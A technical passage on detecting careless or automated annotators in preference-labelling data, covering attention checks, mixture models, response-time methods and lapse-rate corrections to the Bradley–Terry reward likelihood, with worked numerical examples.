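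A low failure rate can be just as misleading. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* compared several survey platforms using three attention checks. Hardly anyone on MTurk failed more than one, although published estimates of careless responding there are high. The samples differ, so the result doesn't directly contradict those estimates. But people who do surveys for a living see many attention checks and have good reason to learn to recognize them.

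Gold questions are harder to recognize, unless annotators compare the questions they were given. An ordinary comparison may go to one or two people, while the same gold question goes to dozens, so any comparison that two colleagues have both seen is probably a test. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on attacks of this kind and warn that a small set of gold questions is especially vulnerable. Suppose each annotator gets ten gold questions at random. Two annotators will share five on average if the organizer has 20 in total, but only one if there are 100. Sending more of the ordinary comparisons to several people also makes the tests harder to pick out, and the repeated labels are useful in themselves.

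### Who remains after exclusion

Removing people who fail checks can change whose preferences the reward model learns. In the 68-country survey, respondents failed often in Brazil, India and Türkiye and much less often in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. Earlier work had found that younger people, men and people with less education fail more often, so the researchers expected this pattern and treated it as a sign that the checks were working. But the same pattern would appear if these groups were less familiar with surveys or found the wording harder.

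Excluding people can make a sample more representative. *The Seity Check-In*, a paper on a well-being questionnaire, excluded a third of the people who started the questionnaire, some for failing an attention check and others for quitting early or living outside the United States. Men made up 64.6% of the people excluded and 55.1% of those kept. The original sample had too many men, so the exclusions brought it closer to the population in its share of men.

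An organizer can check for this by comparing the people who pass with those who fail, and then recruit more people from groups that have shrunk. The Community Alignment organizers removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality or performance checks. They later ran a second round of recruitment for underrepresented groups and published a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Some of the imbalance had other causes. For instance, annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

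If the right answer to a gold question depends on taste, the test screens out annotators with minority tastes as if they were careless. For example, annotators can reject a cruise advertisement offered as a science essay whatever their tastes, but attentive annotators may disagree about whether a long explanation is better than a short one, even when the reward model is confident.

### Annotators that are not people

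Attention checks are designed to catch people who aren't reading, so they can miss language models, which rarely overlook an instruction. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. In *Real-World Summarization*, 76% of crowdworkers failed a simple check that two language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed.

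A label from a language model depends on the content of the comparison, so it isn't a lapse in the usual sense. It will usually be right on gold questions and stay the same when the sides are swapped. The harm is that the organizer paid for a person's preferences and received a model's.

Estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys vary widely. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. They kept five tests that the agents often failed and people almost never did. The most effective checked for signs in typing, such as an unusually even rhythm or too few keystrokes. Others used questions that are easier for a machine than for a person, or instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Among the people surveyed in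 person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through MTurk.

Some of those failures may come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers. Prolific's researchers found less automation. In a study that Retraction Watch covered in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), they flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific sells survey samples, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the result because the company hasn't released its detection tool. Still, MTurk stands out in both studies, and the results suggest that the problem is much smaller on some other platforms.

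Agents can also evade the new tests if their designers know what to expect. Zhang and colleagues gave one designer full knowledge of the tests, and that designer's agent passed every test it attempted. But it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. Agents failed every time when their designers didn't know the tests, so the researchers advise changing the tests regularly.

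Annotators may also ask a chatbot for the answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen answers produced by language models. Attention checks were among the researchers' most common precautions, but an annotator who reads the instructions and pastes the rest into a chatbot will pass them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

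These defenses are harder to use for preference labels because clicking A or B involves no typing. Organizers can record who copies the text of a comparison, as *Whose Assessment of Distress?* did, or ask for written reasons. Community Alignment's annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in the main round, and the organizers removed people who pasted in their explanations or seemed to have used AI to write them.

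Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that needs only the clicks. The organizer has a language model answer the same comparisons, then looks at those where the model chose A. Suppose 90% of people also prefer A on half of these, and people split evenly on the other half. Two attentive annotators will agree 66% of the time when they judge the same comparison, and their answers to two different comparisons from this set will match 58% of the time. The extra 8 points show that both people responded to something in the outputs that the model's choice doesn't capture. An annotator who copies the model always answers A on this set. That matches an attentive colleague's answer 70% of the time, whether or not they judged the same comparison, so the difference is zero.

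Simple agreement would have ranked the copier above the attentive annotators. Someone who clicks at random also gets a difference of zero, so the same score detects both copying and random clicking. The score requires several labels per comparison and a model whose answers resemble those of the model the annotator copied. It can miss people who form their own opinion and then deliberately blend it with the model's answer, though that takes more effort than doing the task honestly.

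## Detecting inattention from answer patterns and response times

Organizers have to plan attention checks before they collect any labels. A developer who receives a finished dataset has only the answers and, if the software recorded them, the response times. Survey researchers look for carelessness in both. Their methods need some adapting because survey respondents all answer the same items, while two annotators may never see the same pair.

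### Survey indices and their cut-offs

The long-string index is the length of a person's longest run of identical answers. Someone who marks "agree" twenty times in a row probably isn't reading, especially if some of the items contradict each other. Even–odd consistency helps detect random answers. The researcher scores the odd- and even-numbered items of each scale separately and calculates how well the two sets of scores correlate for each person. Attentive people who score high on the odd items about sociability tend to score high on the even ones too, but people who answer at random don't show this pattern. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a person's answers as a whole lie from the average answers, allowing for the usual correlations between items. A person who strongly agrees both that they love parties and that they avoid them gets a large distance, although either answer alone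 would be ordinary.

Each index misses some kinds of carelessness. Checking for long runs of identical answers misses most random clicking, which rarely produces them, and comparing odd and even items misses straightliners, whose answers agree perfectly. Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021), in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, simulated several kinds of careless respondents. Mahalanobis distance identified nearly everyone who answered at random, but only 18% of those who mostly chose the middle option and 3% of those who repeated a short sequence such as 1-2-3. Researchers therefore combine several indices and must choose a cut-off for each.

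The share of people flagged depends heavily on the cut-offs. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021), in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, applied three tests in turn to the answers of 2,847 German students to a short questionnaire about science and the environment. With strict cut-offs, they flagged students who averaged under 1 second per item, gave the same answer to every item, or had a Mahalanobis distance beyond the 99th percentile of its expected distribution. This flagged 9.9% of the students. The share rose to 22.8% when they raised the time limit to 2 seconds, flagged anyone who gave the same answer to most of the items on each of the two scales, and moved the last cut-off to the 95th percentile. A researcher could defend either set of cut-offs. The strict set also flagged 44 students whom the looser one did not, which can happen because Mahalanobis distance compares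 each person with whoever is left after the earlier tests.

Schroeders and colleagues also tested the indices on 605 volunteers who filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire. They told 244 of the volunteers to finish quickly without reading the items carefully. In test samples where one person in ten had received this instruction, Mahalanobis distance flagged 18% of the careless group and 13% of the attentive one. Long runs flagged 18% and 10%. They also trained a classifier, made of many small decision trees, on both answers and response times. It flagged 60% of the careless group and 29% of the attentive one. In a sample of 180 people, this is 11 of the 18 careless people and 47 of the 162 attentive ones, so 81% of the flags were wrong.

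People told to hurry may behave differently from people who lose interest on their own, so the real figure could be better or worse. But a version of the classifier that used only answers had done far better on simulated data, where 10–26% of its flags were wrong. Real careless answers seem to be much more varied than simulated ones.

### A model with an attentive and a careless class

A mixture model replaces the cut-offs with a probability. It assumes that each respondent belongs to one of several hidden classes, and in the version that Uglanova and colleagues tested there are two, attentive and careless. In the attentive class, answers depend on the content of the item. If person i has a level tᵢ of the trait that the questionnaire measures, the probability that they give answer k or a higher one to item j is

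P(answer ≥ k) = σ(dⱼtᵢ + cⱼₖ)

Here dⱼ is how strongly the item depends on the trait, and it is negative for items worded in the opposite direction. The number cⱼₖ reflects how readily people give answer k or higher to this item. In the careless class, the formula is

P(answer ≥ k) = σ(zᵢ + cₖ)

This formula no longer includes the trait, and zᵢ is the person's preference for the high or low end of the scale. No term depends on the item, because a careless respondent doesn't take in its content.

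The model then compares how well each class explains a person's answers. Let C be the probability of those answers if the person is careless, A their probability if the person is attentive, and π the share of careless people. By Bayes' rule,

P(careless, given the answers) = πC / (πC + (1 − π)A)

Suppose a questionnaire has four items that praise gardening and four that disparage it, and someone agrees with all eight. Careless people agree with any item 60% of the time, so the probability that a careless person gives these answers is C = 0.6⁸ = 0.017. Attentive people agree with 80% of the items that match their opinion and 20% of those that contradict it, so the probability for an attentive person is A = 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁴ = 0.0007, whether they love gardening or hate it. If 10% of respondents are careless, this person is careless with probability 0.74. If there were only two items of each kind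 and the person agreed with all four, the probability would be 0.36.

If all eight items praised gardening, a gardener would normally agree with every one. When half of the attentive people love gardening, A rises to 0.084 and the probability of carelessness falls to 0.02. So the model needs enough items that attentive people answer differently.

The classes and item parameters are unknown at the start, so Uglanova and colleagues estimate both with the EM algorithm. It calculates each person's probability of being careless from the current parameters, then re-estimates the parameters, weighting each person's answers in each class by the probability that the person belongs to it. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize. The algorithm can end at a poor solution, so they ran it from 25 random starting points and kept the best fit.

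The model was tested on simulated questionnaires under 240 conditions, which varied the number of items, their wording, the differences between them and the kind of carelessness. Each dataset had 500 respondents, of whom either none or 10% were careless. When none were careless, a standard comparison of model fit always favored a model without a careless class. When 10% were careless, questionnaires with five similar items all worded the same way led the model to overestimate their share at about 14%. With ten or more items and mixed wording, the estimates were mostly accurate. Longer questionnaires also made it easier to identify which respondents were careless.

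Straightliners were an exception. The model always detected that some were present but underestimated their share, in the worst case estimating 6% when the true figure was 10%. The underestimate grew when items were added. It also grew when items depended strongly on the trait and were all worded the same way, because attentive people with a firm opinion then also give the same answer throughout.

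In all conditions, the model correctly classified over 90% of attentive people. But as with gold questions, when few people are careless, many of those it flags can be attentive. The simulations were also favorable to the model, because they generated attentive answers from the formula it assumes.

In real answers to a personality questionnaire, the model found far more careless people on MTurk than the attention checks did. The two measures also matched poorly for individuals. Across all four platforms, the correlation between a person's probability of being attentive and the number of checks they passed was only 0.11–0.20, partly because nine people in ten passed four or five checks, so the number passed hardly varied.

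Uglanova and colleagues give two reasons to trust the model. People it classified as careless on one trait tended to be classified as careless on the others too (the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.67). The share of people it classified as careless also differed between platforms much more than the results of the checks did, as expected if MTurk attracts more careless people. But a persistent difficulty with negatively worded items would produce both results if it were more common on MTurk. Uglanova and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment that manipulates carelessness could decide which measure is better. Schroeders and colleagues ran such an experiment without including this model, and their results give little reason for optimism about detecting carelessness from answer patterns.

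The same approach works for sliders, where the long-string index fails because few answers are identical. In *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection*, Zhang, Domingue and colleagues (2025) describe careless slider positions with a single curve that can peak in the middle, at both ends or nowhere. They found more careless respondents with sliders than with a few fixed options, which is a reason for caution with slider ratings like those in PRISM and PluriHarms.

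### From questionnaire items to pairs

For preference labels, the two classes could look like this:

Attentive: P(left) = σ(reward of left output − reward of right output)

Careless: P(left) = q, the same for every pair

Randomizing the sides serves the same purpose as mixed wording. An attentive annotator has to click left on some pairs and right on others to keep choosing the better output, while a straightliner keeps clicking the same side. Randomization also makes the cut-off for long runs less arbitrary. An attentive annotator clicks on each side half the time, so the chance of a run of 15 or more clicks on the same side in 500 comparisons is about 1.5%. If the software doesn't randomize the sides, a long run might mean that one system's outputs were better and always appeared on the same side.

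Even–odd consistency and Mahalanobis distance have no direct equivalent when annotators see different pairs, but agreement with a reward model can replace them. Suppose the reward model gives one output a 90% chance of being preferred in each of 20 comparisons, and an annotator agrees with it on only 10. Random clicking is about 27,000 times as likely as attentive answering to produce those answers (0.5²⁰ versus 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰). Even if only 10% of annotators are careless, this one almost certainly is, as long as the reward model is right about what attentive people prefer.

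The two classes don't cover everyone, however. An annotator who lapses 40% of the time will agree with the reward model on about 15 of the 20 comparisons, and the two-class model will then give a 95% probability that they are attentive. It will give the same probability for someone who always picks the longer response, if that is the better one in 15 cases. An attentive annotator with unusual tastes might agree on only 10, and the model will classify that person as careless. Uglanova and colleagues describe their careless class as a catch-all, and in preference data it would also include attentive annotators who disagree with the reward model. Estimating a separate reliability for each annotator deals with partial lapses, but not with unusual tastes.

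### Fast answers as a sign of carelessness

Response times can reveal carelessness whatever pattern the answers follow. In the experiment by Schroeders and colleagues, a classifier that used only response times did slightly better than one that used only answers. Both detected about 60% of the careless group, but the time-based classifier wrongly flagged 29% of the attentive group, compared with 42% for the answer-based one.

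Ulitzsch and colleagues built times into a mixture model. It doesn't classify a person once and for all. Instead, each person is either attentive or careless on each screen of the questionnaire, with a probability that depends on the person's general attentiveness and on how hard it is to stay attentive on that screen. Attentive answers follow the person's opinions, and their times follow this formula:

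log(time) = usual log time for the item − person's speed − γ × strength of opinion + random variation

The strength of opinion is the distance between the person's trait level and the middle of the item. If γ is positive, people answer faster when their opinion is stronger. Response times for careless answers vary around the same average for all people and items. The model assumes that attentive answers take at least as long as careless ones on average. It has no cut-off time, so a slow answer can still be careless and a fast one attentive.

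In the German student data, the model classified 6.3% of responses as careless. The rate was 8.0% on a screen with seven items and 3.9% on one with five. The estimate for γ was 0.04, so response time fell by about 4% for each standard deviation increase in opinion strength.

Attentive and careless response times overlapped a great deal. A typical careless answer took 2.1 seconds, and the median for all answers was 2.5. Attentive students sped up as they worked through the longer screen, and by its last item the model showed no difference between the average attentive and careless times. When the researchers averaged the times on each screen instead of using a time for each item, the estimated rate of carelessness rose to between 8% and 13%. In a simulation where the true rate was 5%, the averages gave an estimate of 9.4%.

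Preference labels provide even less evidence per screen. Each questionnaire screen had five or seven answers, which all helped to show whether the student was attentive. An annotation screen usually has only one choice and one response time.

### Fast answers as a sign of a clear preference

In Ulitzsch and colleagues' model, strength of opinion is a small correction. The drift-diffusion model from psychology makes it the main explanation of response times. It describes a choice as a gradual accumulation of evidence. After reading both outputs, the annotator starts at zero. The evidence drifts toward the better output at a rate equal to the reward gap, Δ, with random fluctuations on the way. When it reaches a boundary at +a, the annotator chooses A, and when it reaches −a, they choose B. The distance a describes how cautious the annotator is. Then

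P(A over B) = σ(2aΔ)

average decision time = (a/Δ) × [P(A over B) − P(B over A)]

For two equally good outputs, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with an annotator sensitivity of β = 2a, so less cautious annotators are faster and less consistent. The table uses a = 1/2, which gives β = 1.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better output | Average decision time, compared with a tie |
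| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

As the gap grows from 4 to 8, choices hardly change, but decision time halves. Response times are therefore most informative about strong preferences, where choices show little beyond which option the annotator prefers.

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine the two formulas into a simple ratio. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals Δ/a. They calculate this ratio for each pair and fit a linear reward function to the results. In simulations based on three datasets of human decisions, their method misidentified a person's favorite option less often than a method that used choices alone. It needs several answers to the same pair, which preference datasets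 often lack.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, remove that requirement. They first train an ordinary reward model on the choices and estimate how long each comparison should take. A second round of training uses the difference between the actual and expected times to correct the rewards. They designed the loss for this round so that small errors in the expected times barely affect the result. For linear reward functions, they prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error with response times grows only polynomially. Their method also did better in experiments, including one with a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. But they simulated all the response times in these experiments with the drift-diffusion model, so real times may be less helpful.

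Response times can also show how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 annotators slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. The average reward may favor B, but a Bradley–Terry model fit to the choices will favor A. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) recover the average by giving more weight to faster choices, and they prove that this works even if each annotator is anonymous and answers only once. They tested it on 13,793 decisions by 98 people about whether to take a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. Their estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the average of the participants' separately estimated preferences (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). An estimate from choices alone reached 0.994, so there was little room for improvement.

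*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses response times to help a language model infer a new person's tastes from a few examples. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, adding response times raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 71% in predicting the choices of people unlike those in its training data. In simulated data, the gain for unfamiliar tastes was larger, but accuracy on familiar tastes fell by 2 to 6 percentage points.

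Choices between snacks or sums of money take little reading, but *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested response times on comparisons of text. The method uses only the order of the times, ranking each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and training the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps in reward. With simulated times, it needed only 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model's accuracy. But response times didn't help on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot responses labeled by 227 crowdworkers. Ranking the comparisons by how much annotators agreed with each other instead raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 points.

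The researchers suggest that the MultiPref times are misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them. Careless clicks could be another reason. So far, real response times have worked only for simple choices, and the one test on chatbot responses failed.

### What careless clicks do to these methods

The drift-diffusion methods assume that every click ends a real comparison. The harm from a careless click depends on how the method uses the click's response time. Suppose 10% of clicks are careless and take a twentieth of the time an attentive annotator needs to decide between two equally good responses. The table shows the reward gap that each kind of estimate would give with unlimited data, if a is known to be 1/2.

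| Careless clicks | True gap | Choices alone | Average choice divided by average time | Each choice weighted by its own time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Always the longer response | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

Using response times reduces the damage from random clicks. Li, Zhang and colleagues divide the average choice by the average response time. Random clicks bring the average choice closer to zero and lower the average time by nearly the same proportion, so the ratio barely changes. With the weights that Echenique and colleagues use, random clicks in opposite directions cancel on average but make the estimate much less precise.

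Clicks that all favor the longer response don't cancel out. Under Echenique and colleagues' weights, such a click counts more than 100 times as much as one that takes the average time for a tie. A tenth of the annotators clicking this way can make a difference in length that doesn't matter look like a strong preference. The method also has to estimate a, mainly from the shortest response times, which are the most likely to come from careless clicks.

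ResponseRank limits this effect because even the fastest click can only rank first. Still, a careless two-second click ranks above every considered choice in the same group. Sawarni and colleagues also limit response times, but only very long ones.

These calculations don't account for reading time. In the drift-diffusion model, the recorded time includes a delay before the decision begins, which Li, Zhang and colleagues treat as constant and known. Sawarni and colleagues note that this delay may depend on the text in language tasks. If two responses take a minute to read and an annotator clicks after three seconds, subtracting the reading time gives a decision time of −57 seconds. A negative decision time can't be explained by any reward gap, but it is good evidence that the annotator lapsed.

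### Telling an easy comparison from a careless click

A minimum reading time identifies the clearest cases of inattention. At 240 words a minute, two 200-word responses take 100 seconds to read, so an annotator who chooses after 4 seconds can't have read both. The minimum should depend on the material, because 4 seconds was a normal time for Christiano and colleagues' short video clips. It should also allow for comparisons that need little reading, such as when one response refuses to answer or is off topic.

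Text length also helps detect inattention when response times are above the minimum. An attentive annotator needs more time to read longer responses, but a careless one has no reason to slow down. Someone who takes 8 seconds for pairs with 60 words and 9 seconds for pairs with 600 is probably not reading most of the longer ones. Easy comparisons alone can't explain this pattern unless the longer pairs also happen to be easier.

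Comparing each response time with the annotator's own usual time prevents fast readers from looking careless. Kaufmann and colleagues rank times within each annotator for a similar reason, and Ulitzsch and colleagues estimate each person's speed. But someone who never reads usually answers in a few seconds, so none of their answers will look unusually fast. The developer needs the minimum reading time to detect that person, and each annotator's usual time to detect lapses by people who normally read.

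Accuracy can help distinguish careless fast answers from fast answers to easy comparisons. In the drift-diffusion model, fast answers should be right more often than slow ones overall, because most of them come from comparisons with large reward gaps. Among comparisons with the same gap, response time and choice are independent, so fast and slow answers should be equally accurate. Suppose attentive annotators pick the better response 98% of the time when the estimated gap is 4, but the fastest tenth of answers at that gap are right only 74% of the time. If lapses are random clicks, half of these fast answers are lapses, because 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74. These fast lapses alone make up 5% of all answers at that gap.

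Attentive annotators who are less cautious than others would also make more errors among their fast answers. Comparisons with a larger gap between the options can distinguish low caution from random clicking. Low caution is a form of low sensitivity, so the errors it causes become rare as the gap grows, while errors from random clicks do not.

A developer could combine this evidence for a single label using a mixture model like that of Ulitzsch and colleagues. Suppose careless clicks typically take 5 seconds, and the annotator would take about 40 seconds if attentive, given the length of the text and their usual speed. They click after 12 seconds. If the standard deviation of the log times is 0.8 for careless clicks and 0.5 for attentive ones, a 12-second time is 6.2 times as probable for a careless click as for an attentive one. With a lapse rate of 10%, the odds of a lapse are 6.2 × 0.1/0.9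 = 0.69 to 1. If the rewards of the two responses differ by 4, choosing the worse response multiplies these odds by 28, and choosing the better one roughly halves them. The table also shows the result for a shorter pair that would normally take 15 seconds.

| Usual time for an attentive annotator | Chance of a lapse if they chose the better response | Chance of a lapse if they chose the worse response |
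| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 seconds | 26% | 95% |
| 15 seconds | 2% | 54% |

The same 12-second click can be almost certainly attentive or almost certainly careless, and which response the annotator chose has the largest effect on that estimate. Relying on the choice is risky. If the developer deletes labels because they contradict the reward model, the next reward model will fit the remaining labels better whether or not the deleted ones were lapses, and the preferences of attentive annotators with unusual tastes will be lost. Reading time is a safer basis for excluding labels because it doesn't depend on which response the annotator preferred.

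## Putting a lapse rate into the reward likelihood

A developer can keep all the labels, instead of deciding which to delete, and fit the reward with a formula that allows for lapses. Psychophysicists have long fitted such formulas to people's choices, and they disagree about how well it works.

### How one blink flattens a curve

In a typical experiment, an observer looks at two gray patches and says which one contains a faint pattern. The psychometric function gives the chance of a correct answer at each strength of the pattern:

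P(correct) = 1/2 + (1/2 − m) × F(strength)

F rises from 0 for an invisible pattern to 1 for an obvious one. Its threshold is the pattern strength at which F reaches 1/2, and its slope is how steeply it rises there. Observers answer incorrectly a fraction m of the time even when the pattern is most obvious, so the curve for correct answers levels off at 1 − m. Observers who guess when they lapse are wrong on half of their lapses, so m = λ/2.

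Experimenters often assume that m is zero. Wichmann and Hill (2001) give the example of an imaginary observer who does 50 trials at each of six strengths. The observer gets the first 49 trials with the strongest pattern right, but blinks on the last one, guesses and is wrong. If m is zero, this one error in 300 trials cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. The curve then has to approach 100%, so an error on such an easy trial is almost impossible, and only a flatter curve makes the error more likely. If m is also fitted, the best fit has m = 0.014 and a slope of 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

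To see how much this matters in ordinary experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated 336 conditions with 2,000 datasets each. The conditions combined six lapse rates from 0 to 10%, seven choices of stimulus strengths, four totals from 120 to 960 trials, and two ways of fitting the curve, one with m fixed at zero and the other with m free to vary between 0 and 0.06. Assuming no lapses made the slope up to 30% too shallow and moved the threshold by up to 8% of the range of stimuli. The bias was worst in experiments that included very easy trials. Extra trials didn't reduce it, and only made the wrong estimate look more precise. When m could vary, the threshold was off by at most 4% of the range, and both estimates were essentially unbiased with 480 trials or more.

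Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, tried to replicate both results and succeeded only with the first. The assumption of no lapses did bias the estimates, but letting m vary left a systematic bias in both threshold and slope. Prins reports in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the problem was worst with adaptive methods, which choose each stimulus based on the observer's earlier answers.

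The documentation of quickpsy, a program for fitting these curves, describes a smaller rerun with 160 trials at each strength and ten datasets per condition. Its threshold result matches Prins's, but may be weaker support than it seems. The rerun appears to compare the strength at which the fitted curve reaches 75% correct with the strength at which a lapse-free curve does. With a 10% lapse rate, even a perfect fit reaches 75% at a strength of 9.3 instead of 8.85, so some of the apparent bias comes from the definition of the threshold.

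A clearer example is *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, part of the documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, a set of fitting programs that Prins helped to write. It simulates 3,000 trials by an observer who never lapses. The best fit nevertheless has m = 0.066, which would mean a lapse rate of 13%, and its slope is 27% too steep. Even the strongest stimulus was fairly hard, with only 85% of answers correct, so the data don't show where the curve levels off. Curves with m anywhere from 0 to 0.1 fit almost equally well, as long as the threshold and slope change to compensate.

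Real data can be just as uninformative. May and Solomon refitted 14 published sets of contrast judgments with a free lapse rate. The best estimate was zero in half of them and ranged from 0.7% to 8% in the others. One observer's estimated lapse rate was zero with coarse stripes and 6% with fine ones. Allowing for lapses raised the curve's steepness parameter from 1.2 to 6.7 for the fine stripes. The observer's attention could have differed between the two tasks, but May and Solomon note that many such datasets contain no trials near the top of the curve.

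So the disagreement is mainly about which data a free lapse rate needs. Both sides agree that assuming no lapses is a mistake.

### The same formula for rewards

In Liu and colleagues' lapse model, an annotator guesses with probability λ and otherwise answers attentively. If attentive annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, then

P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(Δ)

*Bayesian inference for psychometric functions* (Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann, 2005) derives the psychometric function in the same way, as a mixture of lapses and attentive answers. With a lapse rate of λ, the probability of choosing either option stays between λ/2 and 1 − λ/2, however large the reward gap between them.

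Suppose instead that annotators never lapse but hit the wrong key with probability ε. The formula becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), which is the same curve with ε = λ/2. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether annotators clicked at random or hit the wrong key, but this doesn't matter for fitting the reward.

It matters whether a paper uses λ for the lapse rate or, as Wichmann and Hill do, for the missing height m. The conversion between them depends on the number of options. In *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, λ is 0.02 for a task with two options and 0.03 for a task with four. The observer lapses on 4% of trials in both, but a guess is wrong half the time with two options and three-quarters of the time with four. In *Psychophysical measurements in children*, the lapse rate counts guesses rather than errors, but the paper takes the 19% of easy trials that schoolchildren got wrong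 as a realistic lapse rate. With two options, 19% errors would mean a lapse rate of 38%. A developer who copied Wichmann and Hill's limit of 0.06 into the reward formula as a limit on λ would allow for only half as many lapses as they did.

Some annotators click mostly on one side when they lapse. If q is the probability that a lapsing annotator clicks left, and Δ is now the reward of the left output minus that of the right one, then

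P(left) = λq + (1 − λ)σ(Δ)

*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* also fits a curve whose distance from 0 at the bottom can differ from its distance from 1 at the top. Suppose annotators click left 8% of the time when the left output is far worse, and right 2% of the time when the right output is far worse. Then λq = 0.08 and λ(1 − q) = 0.02, so the lapse rate λ is 10%, and q, the share of lapses that are clicks on the left, is 80%.

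People who read both outputs may also lean slightly to one side, like the shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings. This bias, b, belongs inside the logistic function, as σ(Δ + b), because a large enough reward gap Δ outweighs it. Lapses stay outside the function because they don't depend on the gap. Similarly, an attentive annotator who likes long answers will still reject a terrible one, but an annotator who clicks on the longer answer without reading will choose it however bad it is.

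If the software randomizes the sides and the dataset records only which output won, q cancels out and the simpler formula is correct. Recording the side still helps in judging individual labels. In the example with q = 0.8, suppose the reward model puts one output 4 points above the other and the annotator picks the worse one. The choice is a lapse with probability 0.83 if the worse output was on the left, but 0.55 if it was on the right.

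### What lapses do to a plain Bradley–Terry fit

Suppose annotators lapse 10% of the time, clicking at random, and the developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which has no lapse rate. If the true reward gap between two outputs is 4, an attentive annotator picks the better one 98.2% of the time, so the better output receives 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.982 = 93.4% of the labels. The fitted gap is therefore log(0.934/0.066) = 2.65. The table gives the fitted gap for other true gaps, assuming unlimited labels for each pair.

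| True gap | Share choosing the better output | Gap fitted by plain Bradley–Terry | Fitted gap as a share of the true one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 89% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 | 84% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 | 66% |
| 8 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 37% |

Small gaps shrink by about a tenth, which is the lapse rate. Large gaps shrink much more, because no pair can have a fitted gap above log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The gap between a good answer and a harmful one therefore shrinks far more than the gap between two good answers. The developer can't correct this by rescaling the rewards, because that would work only if every gap shrank by the same factor.

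Lapses also make the fitted gaps depend on which pairs the developer shows. Take three answers to one prompt, X, Y and Z, where Y is better than X by 2 and Z is better than Y by 2. If annotators compare only X with Y and Y with Z, the model puts Z above X by 1.68 + 1.68 = 3.36. If they compare only X with Z, it puts Z above X by 2.65. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the fitted gap is 3.05. The model then predicts that 95.5% of annotators prefer Z to X, when 93.4% do, and that 82% prefer Y to X, when 84% do. The formula with λ = 0.1 recovers the correct gap of 4 between X and Z from any of these sets of comparisons.

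### How much a contradicting label counts

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the reward model has to weigh single clicks. The loss for a label is still −log P, with the new formula for P. Let z be the model's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one, so that z is negative when the label contradicts the model. The gradient measures how strongly the label pushes z upward. Leaving out the sign, it is

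plain Bradley–Terry: 1 − σ(z)

with a lapse rate: (1 − σ(z)) × P(attentive, given the label)

By Bayes' rule, the extra factor is

P(attentive, given the label) = (1 − λ)σ(z) / [λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(z)]

If a label contradicts a fitted reward gap of 4, its probability without lapses is σ(−4) = 0.018. With λ = 0.1, the probability that the label is not a lapse is 0.0162/(0.05 + 0.0162) = 0.24, so the probability that it is a lapse is 0.76. The gradient is multiplied by 0.24 and falls from 0.98 to 0.24.

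| Gap the label contradicts | Gradient, plain Bradley–Terry | Gradient with λ = 0.1 | Probability of a lapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

With a lapse rate, the labels that contradict the model most no longer have the most influence. A label has the most influence when it contradicts a reward gap of about 1.5, and almost none when it contradicts a gap of 8. Some robust losses also have this property. A label that agrees with a gap of 4 has a gradient of about 0.02 with or without the lapse rate.

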